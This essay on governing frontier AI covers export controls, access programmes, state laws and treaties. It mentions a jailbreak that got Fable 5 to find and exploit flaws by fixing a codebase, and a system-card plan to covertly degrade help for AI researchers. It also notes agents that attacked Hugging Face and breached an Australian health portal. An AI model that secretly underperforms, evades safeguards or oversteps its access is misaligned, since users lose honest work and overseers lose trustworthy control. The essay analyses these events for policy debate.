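Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not sell it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and five others, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

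Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June, from more than 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access, but it favours large organisations. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers will need such tools, and the project's roughly 200 members are at most 0.2% of that number.

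Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that American officials worried about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. A private company had made a decision with consequences for national security without a public rule on which partners to avoid.

By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Anthropic still decided whom to admit.

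### Who can use Astra's hacking skills

OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced hacking skills to a small group of "alpha testers". According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI chose the testers best able to defend the public or those most valuable as customers. Fortune also reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

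OpenAI runs its wider access through a programme called Daybreak, which has two levels of approval, Blue and Red. By late November 2026 they worked as follows:

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
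| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

In September, OpenAI said it would widen access to Astra's advanced skills through Daybreak Blue. Three months later, Blue approval alone was not enough to get that access. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more broadly, and says a purchase does not guarantee approval. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, so most independent researchers cannot get Red access, however skilled they are.

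Restricting access too tightly leaves cyber defenders worse off. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models were frequently refusing many defenders' requests. Criminals can use models with weaker safeguards while a hospital security team that follows the rules waits for approval.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, even one in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff.

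The department did not use Executive Order 14409, which had ruled out mandatory licensing only ten days earlier. It relied on export control, the law on what Americans may send abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
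- Export regulations let the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Officials call the second kind of notice an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. The bar on foreign staff came from the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it to that person's country. American citizens and permanent residents were exempt.

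Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone in the world that evening, cutting off far more people than the order covered. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that a user can disguise a location cheaply, and that the order did not prevent an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood that someone had got past Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that this finding was too narrow to justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It said the same standard would stop nearly every new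 model, since no developer can make one that resists all jailbreaks.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It reports that several weaker ones found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the one demonstration attack Fable had produced. If anyone could get the same help from other models, shutting down Fable prevented very little. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders could repeat them fairly easily if they had the report.

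**The government's reasons.** The report came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the account of David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused an earlier request from officials to fix the fault or withdraw the model. If that is accurate, the order was less sudden than the letter alone suggests.

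In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also in the department, is the body that assesses models. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to. Yet according to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both Fable's old safeguards and its new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public has seen no government assessment that would show which account is right.

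There was also reason to suspect that a grudge motivated the order, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills.

More than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had disarmed defenders (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*). On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies listed as "trusted partners", and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of partners "at any time"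 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists what Anthropic agreed to do in return: look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary programming more often than before.

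On 26 June, at officials' request but without an order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at first only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Executive Order 14409 also describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers and officials choose "trusted partners" together. But after June, a developer could hardly treat a request from Washington as optional. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the arrangement.

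### Was access an export?

The government could argue that it had the legal power to issue the order, but no court has decided the question. Export controls clearly cover a model's parameters, because a foreigner who obtained them would have the technology itself. They less clearly cover use of the model by customers, who receive only its answers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export controls, and there would be little need for that bill if the department already had the power.

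Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access to a model resembles a transfer of technology because customers can distill the model, extracting its abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing, because the regulations already allow companies to give foreigners in the United States a program's machine-readable code, from which an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original. It also points out that an order covering every foreigner, including Canadians, is broader than a rule about the intelligence services of certain countries.

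Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, so the department can use the same legal theory again.

### What a fair procedure would need

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions that show what such a process would involve. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, includes questions about the department's evidence, who had assessed it, what Anthropic had to do to regain access and who would decide.

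The public learned of the order only because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg later printed the letter. Keeping the jailbreak secret was reasonable, since publishing it might have helped attackers. But the department could have published the level of danger it considered unacceptable and the conditions for lifting the order. Without this information, Anthropic could not know when it had done enough, and other developers could not tell whether their models would face similar orders.

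The company should see the technical evidence, under a secrecy agreement if necessary, and have a chance to respond. Officials should also run the same test on rival models. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Google and Microsoft that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first. A regulator could use a similar scale but should not let the companies alone decide what counts as severe.

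Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June left the remaining restrictions in force "until further notice". The FRONTIER Act would limit provisional orders to 45 days. The June controls lasted only 18 days, so that limit would not have changed the outcome. But Anthropic is a rich company with powerful customers, and a smaller developer might wait much longer for officials to respond.

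Someone independent of the department has to be able to hear an appeal and overturn the order quickly. An ordinary lawsuit was too slow here, since the controls ended a week after the customer filed one. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and a developer that needs the department's goodwill for its next release will usually do the same. Customers and vetted defenders should also have a right to be heard, because the order may harm them as much as the developer.

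The case for acting first is still serious. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous skills, it is prudent to stop the export and settle the technical merits later. A month-long hearing would be too slow to prevent an attack that takes an hour. This argument supports a halt of a few days before the government shows its evidence, but not keeping the terms for ending the halt secret or applying the order to Anthropic's own engineers, some of whom were needed to fix the fault.

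The order may also discourage people from reporting weaknesses. Amazon's researchers reported one, and their report led to a worldwide shutdown. A researcher who likes using a model, or whose employer depends on it, now has a reason not to report the next weakness they find.

### Chips for hire and biological data

Someone who wants to build a dangerous system rather than use an existing one needs computing power and data. Cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, are well placed to check customers because they already know who pays and how many chips each customer uses. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration ended a year later without finalizing the rule. The Remote Access Security Act would go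 further by letting the department restrict foreigners' remote use of controlled chips, which would close a gap in the export controls.

Customer checks would work best on large training runs. At $2 an hour for each chip, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, and a provider would notice a customer spending that much. But a provider that knows a customer's name may not know who controls the company, and ten front companies could each rent a tenth of the chips from a different provider. Providers would have to report to a common register for anyone to see the whole run. They could do this without reading customers' data, which makes the checks less intrusive than most of the research controls in the draft treaty.

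In biology, data is often harder to get than chips. Maiwald and colleagues could cheaply undo the filtering of their protein model only because they had the missing proteins. Since 2007, the National Institutes of Health has required researchers to apply for access to a database of individual people's genetic and health data, in order to protect those people's privacy. A committee could similarly control access to new measurements of how particular mutations help a virus to spread, and leave other biological data open. It could do little about the viral sequences that are already in public databases around the world.

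### Who gets to study the models

Restricting access to the most capable AI systems protects the public from misuse, but it also means that only companies and governments can study those systems. Both have reasons to hide bad results. A company has a product to sell, and a government may want its own spies to use a system's hacking skills.

Fable 5's system card, the technical document published with the model, gave researchers a further reason to worry. In it, Anthropic said it would make the model less effective for people who asked for help developing frontier language models, without telling them. A researcher comparing two training methods could have received deliberately worse help with one of them and published a false result. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible (*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using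 Claude* (Willison, 2026)). Willison would have preferred it to drop the limits altogether. Visible limits are much better for science, but the company still decides which research its model will help with.

Anthropic has taken some steps to include outsiders. It invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the reporting service HackerOne, and said in June that safety testers would have priority in later expansions of Glasswing. It offers government testers early access to models, staff and computing power. It has made no comparable promise to academics. Researchers also learn less from jailbreaking a public model than from examining one without safeguards, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol under terms set by OpenAI.

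The EU's Digital Services Act offers a better pattern. A national regulator decides which researchers qualify for data from very large online platforms, and the platforms must provide what those researchers need to study certain risks. Under a similar rule for AI, a public body could approve academics and safety groups to work with the unrestricted model on the developer's servers. The developer could log what they did and object to a specific danger, but could not refuse someone for being a critic. Approved researchers would also need computing power. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that shares computers and models with academics, but it is too small to let a university train its own frontier model.

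Each added user increases the risk of a leak, so such a programme could not admit everyone. But a few hundred researchers would be a small addition to the organisations that already use these models, and they would be the only users whose job was to find what the developer had missed.

### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's parameters, or weights, largely solves the problem of research access, because anyone with enough chips can examine the model's internals, retrain it and repeat another team's experiment without asking the developer. Open weights also protect users from losing access because of a decision made elsewhere. After the June order, some European lawmakers complained that Washington held a "kill switch". That episode gives foreign hospitals and banks a good reason to choose a model that nobody can turn off.

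Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Its developer cannot check users' identities, and users can remove its refusals by fine-tuning or choose not to run a classifier. After the June order, Anthropic tested several models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Kimi found the same flaws as Fable had and produced the same demonstration attack. An American order could switch off Fable, but it could not recall the copies of a model like Kimi.

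How long graded access can protect people therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on average. That estimate is more than a year old, covers general ability, and may overrate models that do better on tests than in real work. The gap may be longer for hacking. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without adequate safeguards. That would put those companies about 8 to 14 months behind Mythos Preview, which was announced in April. The earliest date in Anthropic's forecast has just arrived.

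Developers could use part of that time as a trial. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing the largest version almost nine months after the smallest, while it watched for misuse. A developer today could first offer a model through its own servers and publish the weights only if several months of use revealed no serious danger. The developer would lose some customers to rivals that published sooner, and people might still find new dangers after publication.

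Defenders have to use the same months to repair their software. Anthropic says the main delays now come after a flaw is found. People have to confirm it, tell whoever maintains the software, write a repair and get users to install it. A small hospital that is slow to install updates may still be exposed when an open model can find the same flaws.

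## Must the decision be made internationally?

A restriction on AI works only on developers that someone can punish for ignoring it, which is why the US Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 but not Kimi K2.7. Laws made by a single state or country leave some developers unrestricted. An agreement among many countries could cover all developers, but it would be much harder to reach, and a few powerful governments might write it for everyone else.

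### What the state laws require

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish a report before releasing a new model, but it has no ban like the one in SB 1047. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) adds that the law protects whistleblowers and requires reports of critical safety incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it puts lives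 in immediate danger.

SB 53 also covers what companies do with a model before its release. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a large developer must normally send the state's emergency office, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being used internally.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out the ban. The main addition in Illinois's SB 315 is an independent audit. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the three laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, while the federal draft of June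 2026 would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that broke one rule for 30 days could owe $30 million under the federal draft.

None of the three laws lets a state official refuse permission for a model. A state could perhaps go further by banning the sale of models with a certain ability. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all those pigs lived in other states. Developers would be reluctant to lose 39 million potential customers in California, so a ban there might change what they build for everyone. But only about 12% of Americans live in California, and the rest cannot vote there. This matters much less for a law that only requires companies to publish safety plans, which anyone can read.

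### The dispute over pre-emption

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, in Executive Order 14365, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, as saying that the President has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. An executive order cannot do this by itself, but the administration can pressure legislators. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill, according to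 Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

The technology industry wants a single national standard. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That worry is reasonable for age-verification laws, which affect thousands of websites, but it is a weak objection to the frontier laws, which apply to a handful of very large developers and mostly require the same things. The association also estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure rests on its own assumptions about how fast people will adopt AI (Broadband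 Breakfast (2026), *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. In return, the Act would introduce larger fines, independent verification organisations and the emergency orders, which no state law provides.

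The June draft of the bill would have barred state laws on AI development for three years. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, says, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in that time. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its pre-emption clause made it harmful overall.

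On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make the federal rules a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. Courts might struggle to decide which laws are stricter. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were always 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would be weaker in most cases, but its 24-hour deadline for incidents that put lives in danger would be stricter. A floor still seems better, because a state could respond to a new danger while Congress was deadlocked. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argues that any pre-emption will need votes from both parties.

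### One country acting alone

Even federal rules would not reach foreign developers that stay out of the American market, so many people conclude that the United States should not restrict itself:

1. If the United States stops developing a dangerous capability, China will continue.
2. China will then have the capability first.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one.
4. Therefore the United States should not stop unless China does.

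**How close is China?** VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. MIRI's researchers put the gap at about six months in 2025. If that is still right and Chinese companies keep up their pace, a three-month American pause would halve the lead. If they slowed to half speed because they had no newer American models to learn from, they would need a year-long pause to catch up. The argument that a pause would let China catch up is therefore weak against halts of a few weeks, such as OpenAI's in August, and much stronger against the Sanders–Casar pause, which could last for years.

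The size of the lead also depends on American policy. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. At the H100's speed, that many chips could perform about 9 × 10^26 operations in a month. On 16 November the department placed restrictions on Chinese developers renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. A government that fears losing its lead could use such controls to protect it while pausing its own development.

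**Would China follow?** China could hold back its own developers, since it already requires a security assessment before companies offer many AI services to the public. It also has a reason to, because its ruling party values control and is unlikely to want a system that nobody can control. But neither the Chinese nor the American government has offered to stop, and an American example might not be enough. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, but the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviets then secretly expanded their programme into one of the largest in history.

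**Is it worth being first?** The answer depends on whether the winner can control what it builds. Suppose a country scores 100 if it controls the first superintelligence, −50 if its rival does, −1,000 if nobody can, and 0 if neither builds one. In a race, each side has an even chance of finishing first. These invented numbers give the following average scores for one country:

| Chance of losing control | Both stop | Both race | It builds alone | Only the rival builds |
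|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 15 | 89 | −60 |
| 5% | 0 | −26 | 45 | −98 |
| 20% | 0 | −180 | −120 | −240 |

If the risk is 1%, both countries would rather race than stop. At 5%, both would be better off if they both stopped, but each would gain by cheating, so they would need inspections and penalties. At 20%, neither would want to build even without a competitor, and each would only need to be sure that the other had stopped. Agreement would also be difficult if the governments disagreed about the risk, because a country that put it at 1% would keep building.

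In every row, a country that is certain its rival will build does better by racing than by standing aside. That is the best case for the competition argument, but it assumes racing doesn't make the system more dangerous. Suppose a rival without competition would run a 5% risk, and a race would raise it to 15% by pushing both sides to neglect safety. The race would then score −129, worse than the −98 from letting the rival win. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can skimp on safety to finish sooner. It finds that the danger grows with the hostility between the teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about one another's progress.

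The third premise is easiest to accept for a system that its owner can control, since many people would rather a democracy controlled it. If nobody can control the system, it hardly matters which country built it. The argument gives the United States good reason to seek an agreement before any long halt, but it doesn't rule out incident reports or better security, which reduce a company's lead only slightly.

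### An inspectorate

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The new international body would inspect systems, require audits and limit how companies deploy them.

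The IAEA mostly checks whether countries follow rules that governments have already agreed on. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the agency's inspectors account for their nuclear material. The inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. AI has no equally reliable measure, so inspectors would probably start by counting chips, as they would under the draft agreement on superintelligence.

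The governments writing the treaty would decide which capabilities to allow, and a governing board would handle disputes. On the IAEA's 35-member board, some countries get seats because their nuclear industries are advanced, and the full membership elects the rest by region. This gives smaller countries some influence, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons for now and forbids them to everyone else. The same five have vetoes on the UN Security Council, which decides how to respond to serious violations. An AI treaty might similarly leave the most capable models to the United States and China.

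*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) suggests inspecting governments instead of companies. An international body would certify countries whose own regulators enforced agreed standards, and member countries would refuse to trade AI products with uncertified countries. This would require fewer international inspectors and would put pressure on countries that stayed out. However, those countries would lose trade if they refused the standards, despite having no vote on them.

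### A joint laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes one international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Supporters of such projects often compare them to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member country has one vote on the governing council. But any country may build its own particle accelerator outside CERN.

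A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work and that no country be able to use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed. A joint AI laboratory would raise the same problem, because the leading country would have to hand over its advantage, and its rivals would have to stop their own projects before they could be sure that it had done so.

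The laboratory's governing council would decide which capabilities to create, so its voting rules would be important. With one vote per country, small states could outvote the two that contributed most of the chips and researchers. If votes depended on contributions, those two would control the council. The proposal would share the benefits with other countries, but that would not make up for their lack of a say over the risks. A monopoly would end the race and make safety work easier to supervise. It would also put the most dangerous system in one place, where a single theft or a takeover of the council could be disastrous.

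### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence that requires no treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain control of a superintelligence, and that each can sabotage the other's projects. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A government would begin with spying, then secretly interfere with the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could attack power plants or data centres, first with cyberattacks and finally with weapons. Because each side expects sabotage, neither should try for sole dominance. To make escalation less likely, they recommend stating in advance what would provoke an attack and building data centres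 away from cities.

The plan depends on each country knowing what the other is doing. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other, and automated research could produce a breakthrough without a new data centre. Sabotage may also achieve less than the attacker hopes. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme. A country whose data centre is attacked might likewise hide the next one, or strike back.

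In practice, any government capable of sabotage could decide which capabilities were allowed, without having to give reasons. Other countries would have no say, even though a damaged power grid or an escalating war could affect them. This is the least legitimate of the three models, but also the only one that could operate without an agreement. Fear of sabotage may also help persuade governments to accept inspections instead.

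### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which they promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese announcement calls it AI. Neither announcement mentions a limit on capabilities.

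Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The American side of the channel therefore depends partly on a reporting law like the FRONTIER Act. The channel also leaves out other affected countries, such as Australia. VOA notes that Australia says an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals.

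In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying they had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it restricts only how AI is used, so either country could still build a system capable of running a war by itself. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from a Chinese state-run newspaper,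 reports that Xi called more generally for guarding against AI's risks and keeping it under human control.

Accounts of the summit don't make clear whether the dialogue's planned November exchange took place. China objected to the new American chip rule three days before the leaders met, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The talks are worth having because they could make an accident less likely to turn into a military crisis, but neither side has proposed discussing a halt.

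### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year but may not prescribe policy. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings together governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

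Neither body can forbid a capability or inspect a data centre, and their mandate excludes military AI. They do include countries that are left out of the talks between the United States and China. The panel could also help reduce the disagreement over risk that would make a treaty difficult, because Chinese and American scientists would be assessing the same evidence. But the companies hold most of the important evidence about unreleased models, and the panel cannot require them to share it.

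## Would it be better to leave capabilities free and govern their use?

No treaty limits which AI capabilities developers may create, and some researchers think governments should not try to limit capabilities either. These researchers would have governments punish people who misuse AI, regulate risky uses such as medical diagnosis, and help everyone else defend themselves. Their arguments for this approach do not depend on one another.

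### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. It may transform society, but they reject treating it like a separate, highly autonomous species. They expect any transformation to take decades, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new capability has much effect. Narayanan's slides on the paper summarise their policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

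A criminal faces none of those delays, so their case about misuse has to rest on something else. They set it out in a 2026 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*:

1. Rivals can match the best models within months, and building AI requires no material as hard to get as enriched uranium.
2. Restricting who has a capability therefore gains a few months at most, unless governments keep adding restrictions.
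3. Such restrictions rely on a single barrier. A discovery that made training much cheaper could break it, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences.
4. Better defences help no matter who attacks or which model they use.
5. Therefore governments should put most of their effort into defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. Software companies responded to the first internet worms by paying people to report flaws, testing programs automatically and distributing repairs faster. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look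 for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI.

They admit that the transition to the internet was painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They say governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas an official can restrict one company with a single order.

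Rules that cover only the use of finished products would have missed the Hugging Face attack, because it came from an internal test. But Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is compatible with a law on testing. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A statute requiring secure test environments would have none of these features, because it would respond to harm that had already happened, burden the company that caused it, and go through the legislature. It would also leave the agents' skills legal.

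The resilience argument has more trouble with a disaster that leaves no chance to recover. A hospital can restore its files from a backup and defend itself better next time, but nobody could do that after losing control of a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic interventions would make things "much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). But someone who sees a 10% chance that it will not be normal can agree with every defence they propose and still want limits on capabilities. The two approaches are also compatible in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan think that good pre-release testing could give defenders more time to prepare.

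### The cost of delay

When a restriction delays medical progress, people die who would otherwise have been saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom became known for warning about extinction, and he still takes the risk seriously. His main assumption for this paper is that only the interests of people alive today count (a person-affecting view). He leaves the interests of possible future people for later work.

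His simplest model supposes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the chance of the bad outcome is x, launching immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

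which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success extended people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% also comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. A second model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

| Chance of catastrophe if launched today | Risk never falls | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
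|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | Launch now | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, after 2.6 years it has fallen to about 3.4%, and research is reducing it by about 2.3 percentage points a year. In the model, 2.5% of people die of other causes each year, so waiting any longer would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

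But that death rate is too high for a short wait. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, while most people alive today will die decades from now. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the same calculation gives a wait of about 4.3 years and a risk at launch of about 1%.

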